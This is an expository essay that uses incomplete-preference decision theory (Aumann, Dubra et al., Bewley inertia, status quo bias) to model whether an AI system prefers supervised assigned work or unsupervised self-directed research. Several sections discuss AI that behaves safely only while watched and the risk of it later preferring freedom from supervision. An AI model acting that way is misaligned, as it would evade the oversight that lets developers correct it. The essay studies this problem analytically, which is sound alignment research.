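# Incomplete preferences and parity as formal models of indeterminate AI motivation

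## What it means to have no preference between two options

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences if, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. The standard theory excludes such agents by assuming completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good. Since the 1960s, economists and philosophers have studied what follows without this axiom. Their results are relevant to artificial intelligence because developers want to know how a system regards options it has never encountered, such as working without supervision, and the system may not regard them in any particular way.

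### The basic relations and the theorem that needs completeness

Everything starts from weak preference. Write X ≽ Y for "the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds the other attitudes from this one:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold.

In the remaining case, neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds, and the agent has a preferential gap between X and Y. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps. It requires that, for any two options in the set under discussion, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity, which is usually assumed alongside completeness, requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. An agent that satisfies both axioms ranks all the options from best to worst, possibly with ties.

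Much of decision theory rests on that ranking. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked when one can describe an agent as maximising expected utility. Their objects of choice were lotteries, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. To completeness and transitivity they added two axioms:

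- Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Y and a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.
- Independence: if X ≽ Y, then mixing each of them with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the order as it was.

They proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

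The theorem needs completeness because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so an agent whose preferences follow a single scale of numbers has no gaps. The encyclopedia's example shows where a gap would interfere with assigning these numbers. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can measure Bangkok's utility by offering a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and finding the chance of Cardiff at which the person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. A person with gaps in their preferences may have no point of indifference, but instead a range of chances, such as 60% to 85%, at which they prefer neither the lottery nor Bangkok.

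Von Neumann and Morgenstern were fairly open about how much they were assuming when they asked the reader to accept "for the moment" an individual with "a clear intuition of preference" between any two imagined events (quoted in Cailloux and Destercke 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*). The economist Robert Aumann later called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, a remark that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) takes up. Completeness becomes harder to believe as the options become more varied. It is easy to believe for a set of investment portfolios, but less so when the agent has to compare making two more people literate with having two more people live to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

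Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. They argue that rationality constrains the judgments an agent has but doesn't require it to have a judgment about every pair of options. A common weaker requirement, due to Richard Jeffrey, is that the agent's preferences have a completion, meaning a complete ranking that keeps all its strict preferences and follows the other rules. Defenders of the full axiom often argue that agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of foreseen choices that leave an agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had.

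### The small-improvement test

An agent that lacks a strict preference between two options may either be indifferent between them or have a gap in its preferences. The two cases can look the same from the outside, but the small-improvement test distinguishes them.

An agent choosing between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, might prefer neither. Adding a dollar to the first pot would make the agent prefer that pot, while removing a dollar would make it prefer the second. Any change to either pot that matters to the agent would break the tie, as one would expect if it valued the two pots exactly equally.

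The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent surely prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but it may still have no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album. If so, it was not indifferent between the egg and the album, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg once a dollar was added.

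Suppose the agent is indifferent between the egg and the album, and strictly prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. The egg with a dollar is at least as preferable as the egg, and the egg is at least as preferable as the album, so by transitivity the egg with a dollar is at least as preferable as the album. If the album were also at least as preferable as the egg with a dollar, then by transitivity the egg alone would be too, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for the extra dollar. An indifferent agent must therefore strictly prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. If an agent has no preference between the egg and the album and lacks this strict preference, it must have a gap between them.

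The test can show that a gap exists but cannot rule one out, because a gap need only survive some improvements. If adding one dollar produces a preference, adding ten cents might not have. The test also assumes transitivity, which fails for agents that cannot detect small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a row of a thousand coffee cups, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, though anyone can tell the first cup from the last. A drinker who can just distinguish two cups prefers one of them to the other but cannot tell either from the cup halfway between them. This is the same pattern as with the egg and the album, but here it arises because the drinker cannot taste small differences in sweetness.

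The same test applies to an AI system. Let A be supervised work on a project that the developer has assigned, and let B be setting its own research agenda unsupervised, which the system has never been able to do. A+ is a version of A that the system slightly prefers, perhaps because it comes with more computing time, and A− is a version it considers slightly worse. Suppose the system has no strict preference between A and B. If it is indifferent, it prefers A+ to B and B to A−, so making its assigned work even slightly worse would make it prefer independence. If it has a preferential gap, it may have no preference between B and any of the three. In that case, neither a small concession nor a small deterioration in the supervised work would give it a preference between that work and B.

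### Why having to choose does not prove completeness

A quick argument for completeness is that an agent given any two options will end up with one of them, if only by default, so it must have ranked them.

The argument works if preference is defined in terms of choice. Economists who follow revealed preference theory use "prefers X to Y" to describe what an agent chooses or is disposed to choose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, completeness then holds automatically, provided that a choice must be made. But most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, and an agent can choose without one. Someone who can save only the egg or the album from a burning house will grab something. That single choice is equally consistent with a strict preference, indifference or a gap, and tossing a coin is consistent with either of the last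 two. Taping a dollar to the egg helps distinguish them, because an indifferent agent would then take the egg, while an agent with a gap might still choose either. Even someone who cares only about behaviour therefore has to account for an agent that reliably takes the egg with the dollar (A+) over the egg alone (A), yet goes either way between the album (B) and each of them.

Experiments on people give a further reason not to assume that a forced answer reflects a ranking. In a 1988 study that Cailloux and Destercke describe, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked about two programmes for a polluted beach, one that cleaned it completely for $750,000 a year and one that cleaned part of it for $250,000. When 104 subjects chose between the two, 48% chose the full clean-up. With another 170 subjects, the researchers left one figure blank, asked what value would make the programmes equally attractive,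 and inferred each subject's preference from the answer. By this measure, only 12% preferred the full clean-up.

Every subject answered, but the answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Cailloux and Destercke count such reversals as evidence of incompleteness. Their inference relies on a demanding definition, under which a preference must stay the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. A defender of completeness could reply that each subject had a complete ranking under either procedure, and that the procedure changed the ranking. That reply keeps the axiom but gives up the idea that subjects brought their rankings to the experiment.

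### Options that no safe test contains

Anyone with an egg and an album can run the small-improvement test on them. The test is harder to run on B, because B is not available. Some options become available only when a system has enough power or freedom to take them, and by then a bad attitude toward those options may cause harm before anyone can correct it.

The AI safety literature mostly discusses extreme versions of this. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that an AI one can safely test does not see itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone, while the AI whose alignment matters most does. It compares this to testing a co-worker you might make dictator of your country by first making him mock dictator of your town. Abusing mock powers while the townspeople watch, and can still throw him out,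 is a very different option from ordering the army to intimidate parliament. Simulated opportunities have the same defect, since a system fooled by a fake weapon is different from one that builds and understands a real weapon. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", meaning that developers have to get safe behaviour on dangerous inputs by training and testing on safe ones.

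B is far milder than a coup. A developer could let the system pick its own research questions for a week in a sealed environment. But if the developer can end that freedom at any moment, it is a different option from B.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates the evidential problem with the made-up word "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment, a system trained on safe responses has also been trained on saferous ones. For example, if the condition is "a supervisor is watching", a spotless record on A, A+ and A− fits either description. The record alone cannot settle which description is correct, but that does not make the dangerous one likely, and a learner that favours simple rules might well arrive at plain safety.

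People can sometimes judge how someone would act without a direct test. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* adds that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar enough settings with lower stakes. The worry is that this may not be possible with AI. Confidence in the friend also assumes that he already has a settled attitude to murder, whereas an AI system may have no settled attitude to B for an observer to infer.

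### Four hypotheses about the system's attitude to B

A system that has only ever worked on assigned projects, and has never had the chance to set its own agenda, could be in any of at least four states.

1. It has a settled preference that has not shown itself. The system already ranks B above or below A, as Carlsmith's friend already rejects murder, and nothing has yet brought the ranking out.
2. It has a gap. The system can compare other things, but neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A is true of it.
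3. It has a vague preference. It is indeterminate which ranking the system has, as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. This differs from a gap, where it is determinate that the system ranks neither option at least as high as the other.
4. It has no attitude because it does not represent B. Its model of its choices contains no such option. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, note that the set of possible acts in a decision problem is potentially huge and may include acts the decision maker will never consider.

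The fourth state is compatible with completeness because the axiom covers only pairs within a given set of options. A system could rank all the options it represents and still have no attitude to B, if B is not one of them.

### "No fact yet" and "a fact we do not know"

These hypotheses correspond to two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Under the first hypothesis, there is a fact about whether the system prefers B to A, but observers have not found it. Under the others, the system has no ranking of A and B to find, at least for now.

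The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. Incompleteness is *uniquely resolvable* if there is exactly one way to complete the preference, typically because the agent already has a complete preference and could discover it by reflection. It is *multiply resolvable* if there are several ways to complete the preference and nothing yet determines which will come about. It is *irresolvable* if the agent cannot weigh the competing considerations against each other at all, as with a person asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids and the extinction of the giant panda.

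Two small models in Cailloux and Destercke's review illustrate the contrast numerically. Both score options on three criteria, with higher scores better. In the first model, an observer knows only that a woman prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0) and that she ignores any criterion on which two options score the same. The observer can infer that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but cannot infer how she compares (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2). The observer's knowledge of her preferences is incomplete, even if she has a complete ranking, and asking her another question might fill the gap.

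In the second model, the rule is fully known. One option is weakly preferred to another if it scores at least as well on two or more criteria, unless a shortfall of 2 or more on any criterion vetoes it. Neither of the options (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) is weakly preferred to the other. The first scores at least as well on only one criterion, and the second scores better on two but is vetoed because it trails by 2 on the third. Raising the first option to (0.1, 0.1, 2) makes it strictly preferred to the original, but still leaves it unranked against (1, 1, 0). The lack of a ranking therefore passes the small-improvement test, and further information about the rule would not remove it.

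For an AI system, the distinction affects what an investigation of its motives can achieve. If the system has a settled but hidden preference about B, better interviews, better simulations or an examination of its internal workings might reveal it. If its attitude toward B is unsettled, the interview itself might settle it, and the developers would then record an attitude that their questions had produced as one they had discovered.

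## Utility without completeness: Aumann and sets of utility functions

A single utility function compares every pair of options, so it cannot represent two options as unranked. When economists first dropped completeness, they kept a single function but no longer took higher utility to imply preference. Later work replaced the single function with a set of utility functions.

### Aumann's one-way utility

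Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, granted that all the axioms of utility theory describe real people inaccurately, but completeness was the only one he also found hard to accept as a standard of rationality. A person may have to judge "highly hypothetical situations, which he will never face in real life", and may feel unable to give an honest answer. Other decisions are too complex for intuition. Some people are also willing to make only rough comparisons. For example, they may prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed. Aumann doubted that rationality requires them to name the exact chance at which they would switch.

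B (setting its own research agenda unsupervised) is also a highly hypothetical situation for a system that has only worked on assigned projects. But Aumann's person never has to settle the question, whereas developers worry about B because the system may one day face it.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) restates Aumann's axioms in modern terms. Aumann kept transitivity and independence but could not keep the usual continuity axiom, since the cocoa drinker has no exact point of indifference. His replacement concerns three options X, Y and Z. Suppose the agent strictly prefers any lottery between X and Y over Z, as long as the lottery includes some chance of X, however small. Then it does not strictly prefer Z to Y.

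This excludes agents that treat one consideration as infinitely more important than another. For example, an agent that ranks reports by accuracy and uses speed only to break ties will prefer a slow report to a fast one if the slow report has any chance of being more accurate. When that chance drops to zero, the agent prefers the fast report. Expected utility changes smoothly as the chances change, so no utility function could represent this abrupt switch.

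For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, Aumann proved that an agent satisfying these axioms has at least one utility function u with the following property:

If X ≻ Y, then u(X) > u(Y).

The utility of a lottery is still the expected utility of its outcomes. X ≻ Y implies u(X) > u(Y), and with complete preferences the converse also holds. Without completeness, u(X) > u(Y) does not guarantee X ≻ Y, because u can assign X a higher number even when the agent does not rank the two options.

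The utilities therefore no longer reveal which option the system prefers. Suppose that u gives B a utility of 6.5 and A+ (the slightly improved version of the supervised work) 4.5. The system may prefer B, or it may have a gap. These utilities rule out only a preference for A+ over B. Another function that gives B 2.75 and A+ 5.75 might also satisfy Aumann's condition for the same system. Two von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions for the same agent never conflict in this way, because they differ only in their zero point and unit. An observer who had only the function with 6.5 for B, and who read it as a von Neumann-Morgenstern function, would conclude that the system wanted independence.

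Such a function can still guide choice, because an agent that maximises u never picks an option when it strictly prefers another available one. But u also contains information that the agent's preferences don't, and u alone doesn't show which information was added.

Aumann (1964) corrected the original paper, reporting that its Theorem B was false as stated. The theorem does hold if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or under stronger continuity assumptions.

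### Replacing one function with a set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already considered describing an agent with gaps by several numbers per option instead of one, though they did not develop the idea. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, gave it a full theorem for lotteries. Their representation uses a set U of utility functions:

p ≽ q if and only if every function u in U gives p at least as much expected utility as q.

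The agent strictly prefers p to q when p does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. It is indifferent when the two do equally well on every function. It has a gap when p does better on one function and q does better on another. Economists use the same structure when they judge policies by the Pareto criterion, under which one policy is at least as good as another if it leaves nobody worse off. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) points out that this criterion is also incomplete.

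In an example with invented numbers, u₁ scores the supervised and the unsupervised work by how much each helps the developer, and u₂ scores them by how much the system learns from each.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (supervised, slightly better) | 6 | 4 |
| A (supervised) | 5 | 3 |
| A− (supervised, slightly worse) | 4 | 2 |
| B (own agenda, unsupervised) | 2 | 8 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and A above A−, so the system strictly prefers A+ to A and A to A−. B scores below all three on u₁ and above all three on u₂, so the system has a gap between B and every version of the supervised work. Replacing A with A+ does not produce a preference between the supervised work and B, but a large enough change would. Each step from A− to A to A+ adds one point on both functions, so five steps up from A the supervised work scores 10 on u₁ and 8 on u₂, and the system prefers it to B. The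 system prefers B if the supervised work instead falls three steps from A, to scores of 2 and 0.

Dubra and colleagues assume that the possible prizes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of prizes qualifies, as do all sums of money from nothing to a million dollars. A preference over lotteries on such prizes has a representation by a set of continuous utility functions exactly when it satisfies these axioms:

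- Reflexivity: p ≽ p for every lottery p.
- Transitivity, as before.
- Independence, as before.
- Continuity: if one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and the agent weakly prefers each lottery in the first sequence to its counterpart in the second, then p ≽ q.

*A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives an example that shows why continuity needed new wording. Every function in the set gives the worst of three prizes 0 and the best 1, and for each number between 0 and 1, some function gives the middle prize that number. The agent prefers the best prize to the middle one and the middle one to the worst, but it has a gap between the middle prize and every lottery that mixes the best with the worst. The usual continuity axiom requires some such lottery to be better than the middle prize and another to be worse, so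 it fails here, even though a set of functions describes the agent's preferences.

McCarthy and colleagues set out the geometry behind theorems of this kind. Swapping q for p moves probability from some outcomes to others. By independence, only the direction of the move matters, so an agent that welcomes moving all the probability from A to A+ also welcomes moving a tenth of it, whatever else is in the lottery. By transitivity, two welcome moves in a row make a third. The welcome moves therefore form a convex cone, a wedge-shaped region that contains every sum and positive multiple of its members, and continuity ensures that the wedge includes its edges. Flat boundaries through the tip can mark out any such wedge, and each boundary corresponds to one utility function.

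If the agent's preferences were complete, then for any move it would weakly welcome the move, its reverse, or both. The wedge would fill half the space (or all of it, if the agent were indifferent to everything), and a single utility function would be enough. Preferences with gaps require more than one function.

### How far the preferences determine the set

Different sets can describe the same agent. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ to the set in the example doesn't change the preferences, because an option that does at least as well as another on both functions also does at least as well on their average. In general, two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same collection of functions once we include all constants, positive multiples, sums and limits. If the set contains only one function, these operations only change its zero point and unit or turn it into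 a constant, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result is a special case.

Dubra and colleagues left open whether a weaker continuity axiom would be enough for this result. It is enough when there are finitely many prizes, as Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells had in effect shown in 1998, but McCarthy and colleagues proved that it is not enough when there are infinitely many.

### One completion for each weight

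An easy way to fill the gaps in the example is to settle how much each function counts. Give u₁ a weight w between 0 and 1, give u₂ the rest, and rank options by w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂. The four options then have these utilities:

- A+: 4 + 2w
- A: 3 + 2w
- A−: 2 + 2w
- B: 8 − 6w

A has higher utility than B when 3 + 2w > 8 − 6w, that is, when w > 5/8. The corresponding threshold is w = 1/2 for A+ and w = 3/4 for A−.

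| Weight on u₁ | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | B ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ A− |
| Between 1/2 and 5/8 | A+ ≻ B ≻ A ≻ A− |
| Between 5/8 and 3/4 | A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A− |
| Above 3/4 | A+ ≻ A ≻ A− ≻ B |

At each threshold, B ties with the version of A that is overtaking it. The supervised options keep their order throughout, and only B's place changes.

Each weight strictly between 0 and 1 gives both a completion of the system's preferences and one of Aumann's one-way utilities. The two conflicting functions described earlier have w = 1/4 (B 6.5, A+ 4.5) and w = 7/8 (B 2.75, A+ 5.75). So an observer who treats a one-way utility as a full description of the system's preferences is mistaking one completion of those preferences for the preferences themselves.

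Two weights can give the same ranking of the four options and still be different completions, because they rank lotteries differently. At w = 1/4, a system would be indifferent between A+ and a lottery that gives B with a 50% chance and A− otherwise. At w = 1/8, it would be indifferent if the chance of B were 40%. There are infinitely many completions even in this small example.

At the extreme weight w = 1, only u₁ counts. Although u₁ is in the set, ranking by u₁ alone is not a completion, because it loses one of the system's strict preferences. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of A+ and a 1/4 chance of B scores 5 on both functions, whereas A scores 5 on u₁ and 3 on u₂. The system therefore strictly prefers the lottery to A, but u₁ alone ranks them equally.

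### The extension theorem

Other incomplete rankings also have completions. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order can be extended to a complete order. A partial order here is a transitive ranking with gaps but no ties between distinct items. Later work generalized the result to rankings that include indifference.

The proof fills one gap at a time. We choose two options that the agent does not rank, put either one above the other, and add whatever rankings transitivity then requires. If we put B above A, then B must also go above A−, but its place relative to A+ remains open. If we put A above B, then A+ must go above B, but the comparison between B and A− remains open. Neither choice can contradict an existing preference, because that would require the agent to have ranked the pair already. With finitely many options, the process ends in a complete ranking. For infinite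 sets, the proof needs a form of the axiom of choice.

A system's preferences over familiar options usually leave many ways to complete its ranking when new options are added. Suppose a system strictly ranks ten familiar options and has gaps between three new ones and everything else, including each other. The first new option can go in any of 11 places, the second in 12 and the third in 13, so 1,716 complete rankings without ties are consistent with the system's current preferences. A developer could record all its preferences over assigned projects without learning which of these rankings it would adopt, or whether it would adopt any. The rankings are only logical possibilities, and some may be far more likely than others.

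Independence limits how the preferences can be completed. Suppose the system could also choose a poor compromise, supervised work with a little free research, that scores 3 on u₁ and 4 on u₂. This option is unranked against both A and B, so Szpilrajn's method could put it above both. But a fair coin toss between A and B has expected scores of 3.5 and 5.5, which are better on both functions. Any completion that ranks lotteries by expected utility must therefore put the coin toss above the compromise, and so must put at least one of A and B above it too.

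Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore adapted Szpilrajn's method so that each added comparison respects independence and continuity as well as transitivity. They describe a partial order by the expected-utility rankings that extend it. Their theory also covers agents with unsettled beliefs about how likely outcomes are, and for these agents a weighted mix of two rankings can fail to preserve the strict preferences the rankings share. They cite their earlier theorem that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities but agree that some prize is better than another, the only expected-utility rankings that preserve all their shared strict preferences are their own. Weighted mixes work in the example because u₁ and u₂ apply to the same known chances.

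### Present preferences or possible future rankings

The theorem supports reading U as a description of the comparisons the system makes now. The system strictly prefers one option to another when no function in U disagrees, and there is a gap when the functions conflict. A stronger reading, which treats U as a list of rankings the system might come to have, would imply that the system in the example may turn into a u₁-maximiser, a u₂-maximiser or perhaps something in between.

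One problem is that the system's preferences don't determine which utility functions belong on the list. A set containing only u₁ and u₂ represents the same preferences as a set that also contains every blend of them, but the two sets lead to very different predictions. Suppose the system could also choose a better compromise that scores 4 on u₁ and 7 on u₂. A system that ends up following u₁ alone would choose A, and one that follows u₂ alone would choose B, but one that follows a blend would choose the compromise for any weight between 1/3 and 4/5. The system's present comparisons of pairs don't determine which prediction to make. u₁ is also not a completion, as the lottery between A+ and B showed.

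The weights also do not measure how likely each future is. Doubling every score on u₂ leaves all the system's present preferences unchanged but moves the weight at which A overtakes B from w = 5/8 to w = 10/13, and a probability could not depend on the choice of unit. The original threshold therefore does not imply a 3/8 chance that the system will end up preferring supervised work.

The two readings can also lead to different rules for choosing. If U describes the present state, a natural rule is maximality, which permits any option to which the agent strictly prefers no available alternative. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, study a rule that permits only options that are best according to some member of the set. Faced with A, B and the poor compromise that scores 3 and 4, maximality permits all three, while their rule excludes the compromise,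 even if the set includes every blend. A system that kept choosing the compromise would therefore be hard to describe as following one of several possible rankings. (If it could toss a coin between A and B, maximality would exclude the compromise too.)

U can also be read as describing only the observer's ignorance. Cailloux and Destercke describe "robust" methods that begin with all the preference models an analyst considers possible, discard those that conflict with what the person has said, and accept a preference only if every remaining model contains it. The formula is the same as for a set of utility functions. A representation theorem can't show which reading is correct, because it starts from the preferences and doesn't cover how anyone came to know them. Predicting how a gap will close requires evidence about how the system changes.

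Even as a description of the present, the example assumes that B has a definite score on each function. That makes sense if the system already applies standards, such as usefulness and learning, that extend to work it has never done. Without such standards, the set would have to include functions that together give B every possible score. The system would still have a gap between A and B, but no improvement to the supervised work would close it, whereas five small improvements close it in the example.

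## Bewley's model: unsettled beliefs and staying with the status quo

A system may lack a preference between A (supervised work on an assigned project) and B (setting its own research agenda unsupervised) even if it judges both by a single standard. It may know exactly which results it values but have too little evidence about whether B would produce them. The economist Truman Bewley circulated a theory of such missing preferences in 1986 and later published it as *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002). "Knightian" refers to Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't.

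### One utility function and a set of probabilities

Bewley kept a single utility function but gave the agent a set of probability distributions, Π, instead of one. His rule for strict preference is:

X ≻ Y if and only if X has higher expected utility than Y under every distribution in Π.

Suppose a system cares only about how useful its research is. If its own agenda succeeds, B is worth 10 more than A, and if it fails, B is worth 6 less. With the utility of A set at 0 and p as the chance of success, the expected utility of B is 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6. If the system can only narrow p to between 0.3 and 0.7, B's expected utility ranges from −1.2 to 5.2. B is better than A at some of these probabilities and worse at others, so the system has a preferential gap between them.

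The gap remains after small improvements. Increasing the gain from 10 to 11 raises the lowest expected utility only to −0.9. B is better under every probability only if the gain exceeds 14. At 15, the lowest expected utility is 0.3, so the system prefers B.

The proof resembles the one for sets of utility functions, except that each flat boundary of the cone corresponds to a probability distribution. When the agent knows all the relevant probabilities, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory applies unchanged.

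A puzzle about betting partly motivated Bewley. In the standard theory, two people with the same goals and information who make different decisions must often have different probabilities, so they should be willing to bet against each other. Bewley observed that people disagree all the time but rarely bet outside casinos and racetracks. In his model, someone whose probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.7 will buy a ticket worth 1 if the project succeeds only for less than 0.3, and sell it only for more than 0.7. Two such people will bet with each other only if one's lowest probability exceeds the other's highest.

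### Gaps of belief and gaps of taste

Bewley assumed that the agent has a complete ranking once it knows which state of the world it is in. The system in the example prefers a successful B to A, and A to a failed B. Its inability to rank A and B comes entirely from not knowing whether B would succeed.

The earlier system that scored options by usefulness to the developer and by learning had a different kind of gap, since its scores assumed that it knew what each option would bring. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two conditions "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". It models the first with one utility function and many probability distributions, as Bewley did, and the second with one distribution and many utility functions. It shows that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness jointly characterises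 these two models. An agent can also be indecisive in both ways, and *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) proposes separate measures of each kind.

One way to tell whether a gap in a system's preferences comes from unsettled beliefs or from its tastes is to remove the uncertainty and see whether the gap remains. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, assume that an agent can rank any two options whose results don't depend on the state, where a result may be a lottery with known odds. If a system can't rank two such options, at least some of its gaps come from its tastes.

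Evidence can close a gap in belief. Suppose each distribution in the system's set is equivalent to having seen ten earlier trials with between three and seven successes. The system then observes twenty more trials and updates every distribution.

| Successes in 20 trials | Chance of success | Expected utility of B, with A at 0 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 to 0.30 | −3.3 to −1.2 | A |
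| 6 | 0.30 to 0.43 | −1.2 to 0.9 | Gap |
| 12 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 2.0 to 4.1 | B |

A developer who knew the system's utilities and its initial set of probabilities could therefore predict which evidence would lead it to prefer B. But the evidence has to be about B, so a good record on self-chosen projects in a sealed environment helps only to the extent that the chance of success is similar outside that environment.

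Whether a preference is determinate may also depend on the stakes. Hill's *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016) presents a theory in which a preference is indeterminate exactly when the agent's confidence in the relevant beliefs doesn't match the stakes of the decision. An AI system that fits this theory could prefer a week of free research to a week of assigned work, yet have no determinate preference between permanent independence and permanent supervision, even if it had the same evidence about both choices.

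Evidence about outcomes need not close a gap of taste, because it need not change how the system weighs usefulness against learning.

### The inertia assumption

When the system has a gap in its preferences between A and B, maximality allows it to choose either, because it strictly prefers neither. Bewley therefore added inertia, the assumption that an agent leaves the status quo only for something it strictly prefers. If A is the status quo, the system stays with A when success would bring a gain of 10 and moves to B when the gain is 15.

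Inertia doesn't follow from the axioms, which constrain how an agent ranks options regardless of which one it already has. A system that switched to B for a gain of 10 would violate none of them. Bewley writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality", and claims only that the two are compatible. He also argues that inertia simplifies life and protects an agent from exploitation. If the agent accepts only surprise offers that are strictly better than what it has, transitivity guarantees that a series of them can't leave it worse off by its own preferences.

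He gives three versions of the assumption:

- New options arrive as complete surprises, to which the agent had assigned probability zero. The status quo is whatever the agent had planned to do.
- The agent foresees the new options, but its plan uses them only where doing so is strictly better than leaving them out.
- The agent cannot plan for everything. It makes rough plans and abandons them only for an improvement.

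The third version is the most realistic, but Bewley shows that it can leave a person worse off. In his example, a person borrows today against a future income of either 3 or 5, and puts the chance of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3. If the person ignores the small chance that someone will later offer insurance, borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan. When the offer arrives, buying is better under some of these probabilities but not others, so the person declines out of inertia. However unlikely the offer was, borrowing slightly more at the start and planning to buy a little insurance if it became available would have been better under every probability in the set.

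So ignoring a foreseeable option can be a mistake. Bewley's defence is that nobody can list every future option. More computing power would not help, he writes, because "the limiting factor is imagination, not computational capacity". He was writing about people, but an AI system that has never represented B would face the same limit.

### Starting from status quo bias instead

Other economists began with the observation that people tend to keep what they have. In *Rational choice with status quo bias*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) developed a theory in which an agent's choices may depend on which option is the status quo, with standard choice theory as a special case. The agent gives up the status quo only for an option that does better on every utility function in a set. This requires agreement among the agent's criteria rather than among probabilities, as in Bewley's model, so incomplete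 tastes can keep an agent at the status quo just as unsettled beliefs can.

The same two economists later proposed a simpler procedure in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013). The status quo first rules out some of the alternatives, and the agent then maximises one utility function over the rest. The economists cite a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch in which almost half the participants chose the first of two goods. When other participants were first given that good and could swap it for the second, about 90% kept it. The paper also cites critics of such experiments. The result fits inertia but doesn't establish that the participants had gaps in their preferences. In this model, an agent with no status quo has a complete ranking, and its attachment to what it owns comes from the way the status quo rules out alternatives.

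Bewley assumed incomplete preferences and inertia. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, instead assumes status quo bias, together with several other conditions on choice, and derives a set of probabilities like Bewley's. An agent gives up its status quo only for an option that is better under every probability in the set. When there is no status quo, the agent still has a complete ranking, which in one version of the model is based on a single probability from inside the set.

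If that single probability is 0.5, the system in the example assigns B an expected utility of 2. It will choose B over A when neither is the status quo, but it will stay with A if it is already doing A.

Even among people, status quo bias varies with the circumstances. Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2017), in *Limited attention and status quo bias*, report that it is more common when there are more options, and that existing models could not explain this. In their model, the status quo directs the agent's attention as well as constraining its choice.

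### Filling a gap with caution

An agent can also act on a gap without referring to a status quo. Gilboa and colleagues describe an agent with two rankings. The first contains only preferences that the agent could convince others are right, so it may have gaps. The second is complete and guides the agent's choices, and others need only be unable to convince the agent that it is wrong. Two conditions connect them:

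- Consistency: the second ranking keeps every weak preference in the first.
- Caution: if the first ranking does not place an uncertain option at least as high as a certain one, the second places the certain option at least as high.

Together with standard assumptions, these conditions imply that the agent compares options by their lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities. B's lowest expected utility is −1.2 and A's is 0, so the system's second ranking places A above B, although its first ranking still leaves them unranked.

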